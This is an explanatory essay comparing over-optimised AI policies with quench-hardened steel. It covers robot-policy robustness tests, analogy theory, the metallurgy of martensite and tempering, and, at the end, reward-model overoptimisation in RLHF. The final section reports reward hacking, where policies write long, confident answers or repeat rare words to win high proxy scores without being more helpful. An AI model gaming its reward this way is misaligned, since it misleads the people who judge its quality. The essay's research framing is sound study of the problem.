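# Is an over-optimised AI policy brittle in the way quench-hardened steel is?

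## The comparison and the terms it uses

To quench-harden steel, a toolmaker heats it until it glows, then cools it within seconds in water or oil. This makes the steel far harder but also far easier to crack. Tempering, a second and milder heating, restores some of the resistance to cracking. In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which a system chooses an action or output from its input. A policy trained hard on a narrow objective often scores very high on tests that resemble its training, but sometimes fails on inputs that are only slightly different. The resemblance to steel suggests the hypothesis that such training raises peak performance but reduces tolerance for unfamiliar inputs, much as quenching increases hardness but reduces resistance to cracking. If that is right, developers might look for a counterpart to tempering that restores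 some of a policy's tolerance.

### A file and a robot arm

A file has to be harder than the metal it cuts, so manufacturers leave its body very hard. In its hand-tool manual, *TM 9-243*, the US Army tells mechanics never to pry with a file or hammer on one, because a light bending force will snap the body and a blow may shatter it. The tang, the narrow end that fits into the handle, is soft and bends instead. In Universidad Complutense de Madrid's *F513 (quench cracking)*, metallurgists produced the same kind of failure on purpose. They held a steel with 0.7 to 0.8% carbon at 950 °C for 20 minutes, quenched it in water and struck it. Cracks ran through the metal along jagged paths with almost no branching.

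The AI case comes from robotics. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) examined six policies that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a simulated robot arm. On LIBERO, a standard set of 40 tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket, a policy called UniVLA succeeded in 93.9% of 2,000 attempts. The researchers then tested the same policy on the same tasks after moving the camera or changing the lighting. With the largest camera change, which could swing the camera about 28 degrees around the scene, UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of attempts. With the largest lighting change, it succeeded in 88.8%.

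### Terms for steel and for policies

Hardness is a material's resistance to permanent deformation, such as denting or scratching. In the Vickers test, a technician presses a diamond point into the surface with a known force F and measures the average diagonal D of the dent. The hardness is 1.854F/D², so a smaller dent means a harder material. Hardness increases with yield strength, the stress at which permanent deformation begins. Yield strength is roughly a third of the Vickers hardness when both are in the same units, according to the DoITPoMS materials science teaching page *Hardness and work hardening*.

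Toughness is resistance to fracture. Engineers measure it as the energy needed to break a piece, or as the stress intensity (how strongly the load concentrates at the tip of a crack) at which a crack spreads. Toughness differs from hardness, although everyday speech treats the two as near-synonyms. Window glass, for example, is hard but not at all tough. Brittleness is the tendency to break with little or no permanent deformation first, so there is no sagging or bending to warn that a brittle part is about to break.

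Training an AI policy adjusts its parameters, the many numbers inside its network, until its outputs score better on some objective. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, a scoring rule gives each result a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a narrower task, by reinforcement learning or by imitating examples. All six of Sawada and Kasahara's main policies had been fine-tuned on LIBERO. The reward is often a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, and training can raise that score while the outcome they want gets worse.

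Optimisation pressure means how far training has pushed a policy towards a high score on its objective. One rough gauge of it is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If a policy gives output x with probability Q(x) before training and P(x) afterwards, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

summed over all possible outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a policy used to pick between two answers at even odds and now picks the first 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37; at 99% it reaches about 0.64. The number tells a researcher how far the policy has moved, and nothing about whether the move was an improvement.

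The training distribution is the range of inputs a policy trained on, with their frequencies. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the inputs the policy meets in use. Robustness is how well performance holds under a particular kind of change, so it can't be measured until that change is specified. UniVLA is robust to new lighting but performs very poorly when the camera is moved. PredVLA, a far smaller policy in the same study, holds up fairly well under several physical changes, but its performance collapses when the instruction is reworded. Testing each change separately can also miss failures that occur when changes are combined. When Sawada and Kasahara applied all six of their changes at once, at the mildest setting, VLA-JEPA failed 13% of the time, and three quarters of those failures came from set-ups in which it had coped with every change separately.

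Hardness has a milder version of the same problem. *Assessing mechanical properties of materials*, from NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, describes hardness as the result of a defined measuring procedure, not an intrinsic property of the metal. Toughness also varies with temperature and with how fast the load is applied, but an engineer can usually quote a single meaningful toughness figure for a steel under standard conditions. A claim that a policy is robust leaves out most of the information unless it specifies what the policy is robust to.

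### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for the comparison has four parts:

1. Quenching raises the hardness of steel and lowers its toughness through one and the same change.
2. Optimisation pressure raises a policy's real performance on its training distribution.
3. The same pressure lowers the policy's performance on other inputs.
4. The likeness is close enough that a mild later treatment should restore tolerance at a modest cost in peak performance.

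The opening claim is only about metallurgy. Quenching traps carbon in a strained crystal structure called martensite, and Bhadeshia's *Tempered Martensite* attributes much of the metal's stored energy to that trapped carbon. The word "real" in the claim about the training distribution excludes cases where only a proxy improved. A policy that has only learned to score well under its scoring rule has gained nothing equivalent to the hardness of a quenched steel file.

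The claim about other inputs is that training made the policy worse on them, which is stronger than saying it does badly on them. A steel bar was tough before quenching and lost that toughness in the quench. But a policy that could never cope with a moved camera did not lose that ability in training, however badly it does when the camera moves.

The claim about a later treatment is an inference from the other claims, and it is the one of most practical interest. According to MacKenzie (2025), tempering steel above about 150 °C increases its toughness and generally reduces its hardness. One candidate for an AI counterpart is weight interpolation, which mixes a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning in a chosen proportion. Such a treatment might work for reasons unrelated to steel, and its success would then be weak evidence for the comparison. It might also fail even if the rest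 of the argument were correct.

### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lays it out, starts from known similarities between a source and a target, adds some further feature of the source, and concludes that the target plausibly has that feature too. Steel is the source in this case and the policy is the target. John Maynard Keynes supplied terms for the parts in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the features that both sides share, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, arranged such comparisons in two columns, and the steel comparison fits her layout easily enough:

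| Steel | Policy | Standing before any further test |
|---|---|---|
| A hard file snaps under a light bending force | A high-scoring policy fails when the camera moves | Positive |
| A cracked file stays cracked | A policy that fails one attempt starts the next one unchanged | Negative |
| More hardening of the same steel means less toughness | More training of the same policy means less tolerance | Neutral |
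| One change in the crystal causes the gain and the loss | One change in the parameters causes the gain and the loss | Neutral |
| Tempering restores toughness at some cost in hardness | A mild later treatment restores tolerance at some cost in peak score | Neutral, and the conclusion at stake |

Adding up the rows is a poor way to judge the comparison, because similarities are easy to find. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do the same.

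Hesse's remedy was to look down the columns as well as across them. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over, and no essential part of that causal connection may be known to be missing from the target. Physicists once successfully modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but the theory of fluid flow requires that the fluid be conserved. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy was no longer acceptable by Hesse's standard.

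Paul Bartha's more recent account also emphasises connections within the source, but allows them to be logical as well as causal. He requires a prior association, which is a clear link in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be projected, and potential for generalisation, which is some reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target. Only differences that break the link count against the argument. By that standard, the permanence of a crack in a file is a harmless difference as far as the trade-off between hardness and toughness is concerned, because it plays no part in why quenching made the file brittle. The absence of carbon in neural networks would also be a poor objection. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A finding that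 high performance and low tolerance in a policy have separate causes would weaken the comparison, because a developer could then remove the weakness without affecting the performance.

Hesse's causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and asked whether lightning, too, would be attracted by metal points. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but his guess was still reasonable. His next words were "Let the experiment be made." The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule for analogies exists and holds that each such inference depends on particular facts about the systems involved. For policies, many of those facts can be checked, because a researcher can train the same policy for longer and measure what happens to it. The analogy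 can make the hypothesis worth testing, but the evidence for it has to come from the tests.

### Outcome, trade-off and mechanism

A policy could resemble quenched steel in its outcome, its trade-off or its mechanism, and evidence for one of these resemblances is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Likeness of outcome means only that the policy and the steel both do well under intended conditions and fail abruptly outside them. AI researchers have used the word "brittle" in this sense for decades. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) is an early example. It applied the word to expert systems, programs that embodied a specialist's knowledge, because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limitations. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It matched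 experts when used as intended. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, though, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, and the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended. MYCIN used a collection of rules and was never trained, so its brittleness can't have come from optimisation pressure.

Later uses of "brittle" also point to gaps in what a system was trained to handle. The news report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes the researcher Missy Cummings, who in 2020 defined brittle AI as AI that cannot generalise or adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. Major General Daniel Simpson described a target-recognition program that had learned from images of a single missile at an oblique angle. When it was shown several missiles from almost overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time but 90%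 confident. The false confidence is a fair match for steel that breaks without bending first. But Simpson blamed unsuitable training data, and more varied data might have fixed the fault without making the program worse at anything else.

Likeness of trade-off also requires one quantity to rise while the other falls as the treatment goes further. A single high score beside a single low one can't show this, and neither can a comparison between different policies. The policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 96.75% of standard LIBERO attempts, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.7% in Sawada and Kasahara's tests, so the two are almost equal in "hardness". On the altered tasks of *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which vary the camera, lighting, wording and four other things, the first scored about 80% and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%. The older OpenVLA, from which OpenVLA-OFT derives, scored 15.6%, so changes in design and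 training recipe can make a large difference. To test for a trade-off, researchers need to measure the same policy's performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at several stages of training.

Memorisation is a rival explanation that involves no trade. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes LIBERO scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation, because the benchmark reuses its training tasks with imperceptible changes. A policy that reached 94% by memorising would have been narrow from the start, with no earlier tolerance for the training to destroy. This explanation looks plausible for UniVLA. It fits the policy in *RoboSeed* less well, since that policy still succeeded in 65.67% of attempts with altered camera views and 60.77% with altered robot starting positions, and such changes ought to break a memorised link between picture and movement.

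An over-optimised policy and quenched steel would share a mechanism if a single internal change in the policy produced both the gain and the loss, as trapped carbon produces both hardness and brittleness in steel. Outcomes can match closely without a shared mechanism. For example, atoms give off light at sharply separate frequencies, as tuning forks do with sound, so some nineteenth-century physicists searched the spectra for the patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory later explained the frequencies in an entirely different way.

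The hope of a tempering step for AI depends mainly on the mechanism behind the brittleness. A metallurgist can expect reheating to help because heat lets trapped carbon leave the crystal. A developer who knows only that longer training lowers a policy's tolerance has a reason to stop sooner, but can't yet infer that a later treatment would restore the tolerance.

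## Why quenched steel is hard and brittle, and what tempering changes

Quenching traps carbon because iron changes its crystal structure as it cools. Above roughly 730 to 900 °C, depending on the steel's carbon content, the iron atoms form austenite, a crystal of cubes with an atom at each corner and one in the middle of each face. Carbon atoms are much smaller and fit into the gaps, so austenite can dissolve up to about 2% carbon by weight. The stable form of iron at room temperature is ferrite, whose cubes have an atom at each corner and one at the centre. Ferrite can dissolve at most 0.02% carbon, so nearly all the carbon in a 0.4% carbon steel has to leave the crystal for the steel to reach its stable state.

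When steel cools slowly, its carbon has time to collect into particles of cementite, a hard compound with three iron atoms to each carbon atom, and the iron around them becomes soft ferrite. Simulated annealing, a computer search method, was modelled on this gradual settling into a low-energy arrangement. In a quench, the steel cools too quickly for the carbon to move far. At a lower temperature, the austenite turns into martensite with the carbon still inside. In one steel with 0.4% carbon, this change begins at about 220 °C.

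Strong evidence shows that no atoms migrate during this change. Bhadeshia points out in *Steels* that martensite has exactly the same composition as the austenite it replaced, and that in some alloys it forms at temperatures so low that even carbon can't move. Its plates can also grow at 1,100 metres per second, whereas the fastest recorded solidification front, in pure nickel, moved at about 80. The atoms shift together, shortening the crystal along one axis and widening it along the other two until its atomic pattern changes from that of austenite to that of ferrite, except that the trapped carbon keeps it slightly stretched in one direction.

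Waiting longer at a given temperature produces almost no extra martensite. The fraction V that has formed depends on how far the temperature T has fallen below the starting temperature M_S:

1 − V = exp[−0.011(M_S − T)].

At a hundred degrees below the temperature where martensite starts to form, two thirds of the austenite has transformed, and at two hundred degrees below, 89% has. The rest, called retained austenite, is fairly soft, but it can cause trouble during tempering.

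### Where the hardness comes from

A metal deforms permanently when dislocations move through it. A dislocation is a line along which the rows of atoms don't line up. It lets one part of the crystal slip past another a row at a time, which takes far less force than shifting a whole sheet of atoms. Anything that obstructs dislocations makes the metal harder. Knife Steel Nerds' *What Happens During Tempering of Steel?* lists four obstructions in martensite: the carbon atoms in the gaps between iron atoms, the stretched shape of the crystal, a dense tangle of other dislocations, and the boundaries between its small blocks of crystal.

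Only the dissolved atoms and the stretching come directly from trapped carbon. The tangle and the boundaries result from the sudden change of shape, which also occurs in materials that contain no carbon. Some of those materials are soft. Martensite has a Vickers hardness of about 30 in a frozen mixture of argon and nitrogen and about 200 in a copper-aluminium alloy, compared with 600 in the steel with 0.4% carbon. The comparison is loose because these materials differ in many other ways, but it shows that a martensitic structure is not enough on its own to make something as hard as a file.

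Stored energy is another measure of how far the quenched structure is from equilibrium. Bhadeshia calculated it for a low-alloy steel with 0.2% carbon and 1.5% manganese, relative to an equilibrium mixture of ferrite, cementite and graphite.

| Source of stored energy in the martensite | J/mol |
|---|---|
| Carbon trapped in the crystal | 629 |
| Strain from the change of shape | 600 |
| Iron and manganese atoms unable to redistribute | 315 |
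| Boundaries between mirror-image regions inside the plates | 100 |
| Cementite in place of graphite | 70 |
| Total | 1,714 |

Trapped carbon makes the largest contribution, 37% of the total, even though this steel contains little carbon. Strain is a close second. The premise that "one and the same change" makes steel hard and brittle is therefore right if the change means the whole transformation to martensite, but too simple if it means only the carbon.

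The energy total explains why mild heating has any effect, though it does not measure hardness. Martensite would turn into ferrite and cementite straight away if its atoms could move, but they hardly can at room temperature, so the structure lasts.

### How a hard steel breaks

Steel parts have flaws, such as a scratch, a speck of slag or a crack left by the quench. Under load, stress concentrates at the tip of the flaw. In a soft steel, dislocations near the tip move and the metal there yields. This blunts the tip, spreads the stress over a wider region and uses up energy that would otherwise drive the crack. In martensite, the same obstacles that keep the surface from denting also hold back this yielding, so the stress at the tip keeps rising until the metal separates.

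Engineers measure resistance to this kind of failure as fracture toughness, K_IC. For a crack of length 2a through a wide plate under a tensile stress σ, the stress intensity at the tip is K = σ√(πa). K_IC is the value of K at which the crack spreads in a thick piece, where the surrounding metal prevents the region near the tip from thinning and so makes yielding hardest. Setting K equal to K_IC and solving for a gives the critical crack size:

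a = (1/π)(K_IC/σ)².

Because toughness enters as a square, doubling K_IC quadruples the length of crack that a part can survive.

Much of the available data concerns 4340, a nickel-chromium-molybdenum steel with 0.4% carbon that the US Army has used in guided projectiles. In 1976, Ritchie, Francis and Server reported tests on pieces heated to 870 °C, quenched in oil and left untempered, in *Evaluation of Toughness in AISI 4340 Alloy Steel*. Three specimens had K_IC values of 34.2, 42.9 and 35.5 MPa√m, averaging 37.5. With that average, the critical size a at a stress of 800 MPa is about 0.7 mm. The steel's yield strength was 1,593 MPa, so a crack 1.4 mm long from end to end could break a part at about half the load needed to bend it permanently.

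Tempering makes the steel tougher. Ritchie and Horn (1977), in *Further Considerations on the Inconsistancy in Toughness Evaluation of Ultra-High Strength Steel*, measured a fracture toughness of 56 MPa√m in 4340 steel quenched from 870 °C and tempered for an hour at 200 °C. That raises the critical size at 800 MPa to about 1.6 mm. But the untempered and tempered figures come from different batches of steel, and the tempered batch was purer, so tempering may not account for the whole difference.

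300-M, which is essentially 4340 with extra silicon, allows a fairer comparison. *Mechanisms of Tempered Martensite Embrittlement in Low Alloy Steels* (Horn and Ritchie, 1978) reports that quenched pieces from a single batch had a K_IC of 35 MPa√m without tempering and 65 MPa√m after an hour at 300 °C. Tempering therefore raises the critical crack size at a stress of 800 MPa from 0.6 mm to 2.1 mm.

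Local deformation does little to resist cracking in as-quenched steel, as the small size of the yielded region at the crack tip shows. The region's width is roughly (1/π)(K_IC/σ_y)², where σ_y is the yield strength. For the untempered 4340, the width is less than 0.2 mm. In a softer steel with a yield strength of 500 MPa and a K_IC of 150 MPa√m (round numbers, for illustration), it would be almost 3 cm.

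Toughness does not depend on hardness alone. Wong, Levy and Czyrklis (1979), in *Fracture Toughness and Stress Corrosion Characteristics of Ultrahigh-Strength 4340 Steel*, gathered results from nine investigations. Fracture toughness (K_IC) fell as yield strength rose, but the results were too scattered to establish a precise rate of decline. Purity accounted for some large differences. Steel melted in air had a K_IC of about 45 MPa√m, while steel remelted in a vacuum reached 58 to 62 MPa√m at nearly the same yield strength. Raising the combined sulphur and phosphorus content from 0.01% to 0.05% could halve the toughness.

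These findings complicate the comparison with AI, because a hard piece of steel may be brittle partly due to impurities. Even where hardness and toughness do trade off, a steelmaker can often remove harmful impurities to make the steel tougher without losing strength.

### Two steels of equal strength

Ritchie and colleagues wanted to explain why the same heat treatment raised one standard measure of 4340 steel's toughness and lowered the other. Earlier researchers had found that heating the steel to 1,200 °C before the quench, instead of the usual 870 °C, doubled its K_IC without lowering its yield strength. But the treatment also reduced the energy the steel absorbed in a Charpy test, in which a pendulum hammer breaks a notched bar 10 mm square. The notch has a rounded tip with a radius of 0.25 mm, whereas a K_IC specimen contains a real crack, grown by repeated loading, with a much sharper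 tip.

The researchers compared two quenched, untempered structures. One had been held at 870 °C for an hour, and the other at 1,200 °C for an hour and at 870 °C for half an hour.

| | Heated to 870 °C | Heated to 1,200 °C, then held at 870 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Yield strength | 1,593 MPa | 1,593 MPa |
| K_IC, from a sharp crack | 34 to 43 MPa√m | 67 to 73 MPa√m |
| Charpy energy, from a blunt notch | 8 to 10 J | 3 to 8 J |
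| Width of the original austenite grains | 0.024 to 0.032 mm | 0.254 to 0.360 mm |

The gap in Charpy energy is small, as they acknowledged, and might not be convincing by itself, so they made a series of bars with tips ranging from a true crack to a notch of 0.58 mm radius, broke them with an instrumented hammer, and calculated an apparent toughness for each. With a true crack, the steel heated to 1,200 °C was tougher, at 54 to 60 MPa√m against 33 to 40 for the conventionally treated steel. The order reversed at a notch radius of about 0.05 mm. At about 0.25 mm, the conventionally treated steel had risen to 116 MPa√m, while the steel heated to 1,200 °C stayed at 54 to 60.

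The difference came from how each structure responded to the sharpness of the flaw. The speed of loading could not be the cause, because the hammer struck every bar in this series. Ductile tearing at the edges of the fracture could not be the cause either, because it made up less than 4% of the broken surface in both steels.

Their explanation depends on where the stress peaks. Ahead of a sharp crack, the peak lies very close to the tip. For the crack to run, the stress has to exceed the metal's fracture stress, σ_F, over some minimum distance, which in these steels was about the width of a grain. Larger grains make this distance longer and so raise K_IC. Ahead of a blunt notch, the stress peaks much further in, and the minimum distance no longer matters. The result then depends on the fracture stress, which was lower in the coarse-grained steel. Large grains have less boundary area between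 them, so the same amount of phosphorus and sulphur covers the boundaries more thickly and weakens them.

For a notch of radius ρ, a simple model gives the apparent toughness as

K_A ≈ 2.9 σ_y [exp(σ_F/σ_y − 1) − 1]^½ √ρ.

Below a limiting notch radius ρ₀, K_A stays at its value for a true crack. That radius was about 0.025 mm in the fine-grained steel and 0.28 mm in the coarse-grained one, close to their grain sizes. The coarse steel is tougher when the crack is sharp, but the fine steel's toughness starts to rise at a much smaller radius and rises more steeply, so the fine steel is tougher when the notch is blunt enough. The model strictly applies only to fractures governed by stress, and failure in 4340 is more complicated, as Ritchie and colleagues noted, but this reversal was measured and doesn't depend on the model.

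Ritchie and Horn also found the same reversal in their purer batch, with and without tempering at 200 °C, and under slow bending as well as impact. In the tempered steel, quenching from 1,200 °C instead of 870 °C raised K_IC from 56 to 92 MPa√m while the Charpy energy fell. Most of these specimens failed by tearing, as small holes opened around particles in the metal and joined up. The hotter treatment dissolved many of the particles and left the rest further apart, which helped the steel resist sharp cracks, but it also reduced how far the metal could stretch before it tore.

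Other metallurgists had credited the higher K_IC to thin films of retained austenite. Ritchie and Horn measured the austenite in untempered pieces and found the same amount whatever the heating temperature. Nearly all of it had turned into martensite by the time the steel yielded, so it could hardly have held cracks back.

In lower-strength steels, one figure is usually enough because the results of the two kinds of test tend to rise and fall together, but this isn't true of these very strong steels. *An Investigation of Metallurgical Factors Which Affect Fracture Toughness* (Wood, Parker and Zackay, 1973) had already compared five of them and found no correlation between Charpy energy and K_IC. Anyone choosing between the two 4340 treatments has to know whether the part is more likely to contain a crack or a dent. In this respect, the toughness of very strong steel is more like a policy's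 robustness than one would expect from a single standard figure.

### What happens as quenched steel warms up

Tempering works because carbon atoms can move through iron at much lower temperatures than iron atoms can. Ferrite has three gaps per iron atom where a carbon atom can sit, and in a steel with 0.4% carbon fewer than 1% of them are full, so a carbon atom almost always has an empty gap beside it. An iron or manganese atom can move only if a neighbouring site in the crystal is vacant, and even close to the melting point only about one site in a million is vacant. Moderate heat therefore releases the carbon while leaving most of the plate structure in place.

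The table below lists the changes that occur during roughly an hour at each temperature, according to Bhadeshia. Those in the bottom row take much longer. The changes overlap and vary with composition.

| Tempering temperature | What changes |
|---|---|
| From about 50 °C | In high-carbon steels, carbon starts to form tiny particles called transition carbides |
| About 200 °C | In low-carbon steels with many crystal defects, fine cementite can form directly |
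| 200 to 300 °C | Retained austenite breaks down into ferrite and cementite |
| About 400 °C | Cementite particles grow, and dislocations rearrange and partly disappear |
| Above about 500 °C | In steels with enough molybdenum, vanadium or chromium, new carbides replace the cementite |
| 730 °C for three weeks | Rounded grains of soft ferrite replace the old plates, with large balls of cementite among them |

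As carbon leaves the crystal and the tangle of dislocations thins out, the remaining dislocations move more easily. The metal near a crack tip can yield again, and the surface becomes easier to dent. In a plain carbon steel, hardness falls steadily as the tempering temperature rises, and toughness generally improves. The new particles counteract this softening by obstructing dislocations. In some steels, transition carbides 2 to 4 nanometres across can obstruct them enough to raise hardness slightly at first. Dislocations cut through particles that are too small and easily get past large, widely spaced ones, so particles of intermediate size obstruct them best.

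Steel can be tempered at a lower temperature for longer, but the time needed rises steeply as the temperature falls. In the 1940s, Hollomon and Jaffe found that the degree of tempering depends on T(C + log t), where T is the absolute temperature, t is the time in hours and C is a constant, about 19.5 for low-carbon steels. With that value, 100 hours at 450 °C has the same effect as a little under 15 minutes at 550 °C.

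Mild tempering often makes quenched steel tougher without reducing its strength, although tempering is usually described as giving up hardness for toughness. In Horn and Ritchie's tests, tempering quenched 300-M at 300 °C raised its fracture toughness (K_IC) from 35 to 65 and brought its strength to a peak. The strength of 4340 peaked after tempering at 200 °C. Manufacturers commonly temper the two steels at these temperatures.

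Part of the reason may be that untempered martensite starts to yield at lower stresses than its hardness suggests. Wood and colleagues stretched steel bars and measured the movement with gauges sensitive to about 0.00025 mm. The untempered bars began to yield very slightly at stresses far below those at which the ordinary test would have detected any yielding. Tempering quickly raised the stress at which this slight yielding began, called the "micro" yield strength, to the level of the ordinary yield strength.

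The fourth premise of the comparison with AI, that a later treatment restores tolerance with a modest trade-off, if anything overstates the trade-off for steel. In some steels, the right mild treatment involves no trade-off. But the temperature has to be right, because temperatures just above it can do harm.

### When more heat makes steel worse

Horn and Ritchie's quenched 300-M steel had a fracture toughness (K_IC) about 5 MPa√m lower when tempered at 400 °C than at 300 °C, and its strength was lower too. Metallurgists call this loss of toughness tempered martensite embrittlement. It occurs in many strong steels tempered somewhere between 250 and 450 °C, and tempering at higher temperatures raises the toughness again.

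Retained austenite made the damage far worse. When Horn and Ritchie cooled 300-M slowly enough to keep 25% austenite, the corresponding drop in toughness was about 70 MPa√m. They proposed that the heat turns some of the austenite between the plates into brittle cementite, which takes carbon from the rest. The depleted austenite would then change into fresh, untempered martensite as soon as the steel is loaded, partly restoring the structure that tempering was supposed to remove.

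They did not claim this was the only cause. Phosphorus and other impurities at the old grain boundaries also contribute, and very pure laboratory steels showed no such loss at room temperature, although it appeared in later tests at −196 °C. The silicon in 300-M delays the formation of cementite, so embrittlement begins at a higher temperature in 300-M than in 4340.

Faster tempering can reduce this embrittlement. In *The Role of Retained Austenite in Tempered Martensite Embrittlement*, Euser, Williamson and colleagues (2021) tempered 4340 steel for 1, 10 or 100 seconds instead of the usual hour, and the dip in toughness became shallower.

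A separate kind of embrittlement can follow tempering at higher temperatures. If an alloy steel is tempered above 600 °C and then held between 350 and 550 °C, or cooled slowly through that range, impurities such as phosphorus, tin and antimony gather at the old austenite grain boundaries, and the steel tends to break along them. (Bhadeshia gives a higher temperature, around 650 °C, as promoting this damage.) Heating the steel further reverses the damage by dispersing the impurities, and cooling it quickly afterwards stops them from gathering again. Steelmakers can also add about 0.5% molybdenum, which holds phosphorus in place.

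Some steels are better left untempered. Bhadeshia notes that untempered low-carbon martensitic steels are sometimes both tougher and stronger than tempered ones. They have less trapped carbon to make them brittle, and tempering can introduce a new weakness. In clean low-carbon martensite, the cementite that forms during tempering can grow into particles large enough to crack, and each broken particle is a starting point for a larger crack.

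In steels rich in molybdenum, vanadium or similar elements, tempering can increase hardness, an effect called secondary hardening. Hardness first falls as cementite forms, then rises again at higher temperatures as fine alloy carbides replace the cementite. In a typical one-hour treatment, secondary hardening needs about 500 °C because the metal atoms that form these carbides move through the steel much more slowly than carbon does.

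The useful range of tempering temperatures can be narrow. AerMet 100, a steel with about 13% cobalt and 11% nickel, is least tough after five hours at 430 °C, because relatively coarse plates of cementite have formed. At 470 °C, finer molybdenum carbides have replaced the cementite, and the steel reaches its best combination of strength and toughness. The cobalt helps by preserving the dislocations on which those carbides form. A metallurgist who tried only 430 °C might conclude that tempering does not suit this steel.

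### How some materials avoid the conflict

The same obstacles that make martensite strong also keep a crack tip from yielding. Strength and toughness conflict in most structural materials for much the same reason. But some materials have both, usually because one feature of their structure provides strength and another resists cracking.

Metallic glasses, for example, are metals whose atoms have no regular crystal arrangement, so they contain no dislocations and are very strong. They deform along narrow bands of shear, and in an ordinary metallic glass under tension a single band can cross the whole piece and break it. Materials scientists have made zirconium-based versions containing small branching crystals, spaced closely enough to stop a band before it becomes a fatal crack. These have reached a fracture toughness of 100 to 160 MPa√m at yield strengths of 1.1 to 1.5 GPa, compared with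 37.5 MPa√m at 1.6 GPa for the untempered 4340. A palladium-based glass without any crystals reached about 200 MPa√m at more than 1.5 GPa. Its composition lets shear bands form easily but makes it hard for them to open into cracks, so many small bands share the deformation. It was very expensive, and when it was new its makers could produce pieces only about 6 mm thick.

Mother-of-pearl is about 95% aragonite, a brittle mineral that makes it strong. The aragonite forms thin plates with a layer of natural polymer between them. The polymer lets the plates slide by about a thousandth of a millimetre before their rough surfaces stop them, which is enough to relieve high local stress. Mother-of-pearl is at least ten times as tough as either ingredient alone. Researchers copied the design with alumina and an acrylic plastic and made a ceramic with a toughness above 30 MPa√m, compared with 2 or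 3 for some ordinary silicon carbide.

Silicon carbide can become tougher if its grains have thin, weak glassy films between them, because a crack then follows the films instead of cutting straight through the grains. Behind the crack tip, the interlocking grains rub against each other and hold the two sides together, which raises toughness to nearly 10 MPa√m. The films make it harder for a crack to keep growing but don't affect how easily one starts.

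Unlike heavily tempered steel, none of these materials becomes tough by losing some of its strength. If some AI policies do turn out to trade peak performance for tolerance, tempering is only one of the possible remedies from materials science. Adding a separate component that limits the damage from a failure might be closer to what engineers do with glass and ceramics.

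## Two meanings of over-optimisation, and which one could match brittleness

Researchers use "over-optimised" for two different failures, and whether any AI policy trades peak performance for tolerance depends first on which one is meant. One is overshoot on a proxy, where training pushes a score so high that it no longer tracks what the designers want, and the policy gets worse at its actual job. The other is specialisation, where a design suits the conditions its makers expected so closely that it copes badly with others. Both can be called "brittle". Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write of "brittle policies that exploit loopholes", although they measured overshoot.

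### Overshoot on a proxy

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. This is now Goodhart's law, which people usually quote in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Developers of language models run into the problem because human judgement is slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the score is the proxy. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes how a policy may learn to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or to repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives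 them high scores.

Overshoot differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert points out that a policy that overshoots has become better at raising its score, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treat overfitting as one form of Goodhart's law, with a model's score on its limited training data serving as the proxy. On either usage, the way to detect overshoot is to compare the proxy with an independent measure of quality.

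Gao and colleagues made that comparison with GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. They needed to check the true score many thousands of times, and human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models as proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's preferences between pairs of answers.

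They optimised against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so the policy's parameters never change. Reinforcement learning does change them. In both cases the researchers measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

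KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier turn. Both coefficients depend on the reward model. The values α = 1 and β = 0.25 make the arithmetic easy for best-of-n:

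| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

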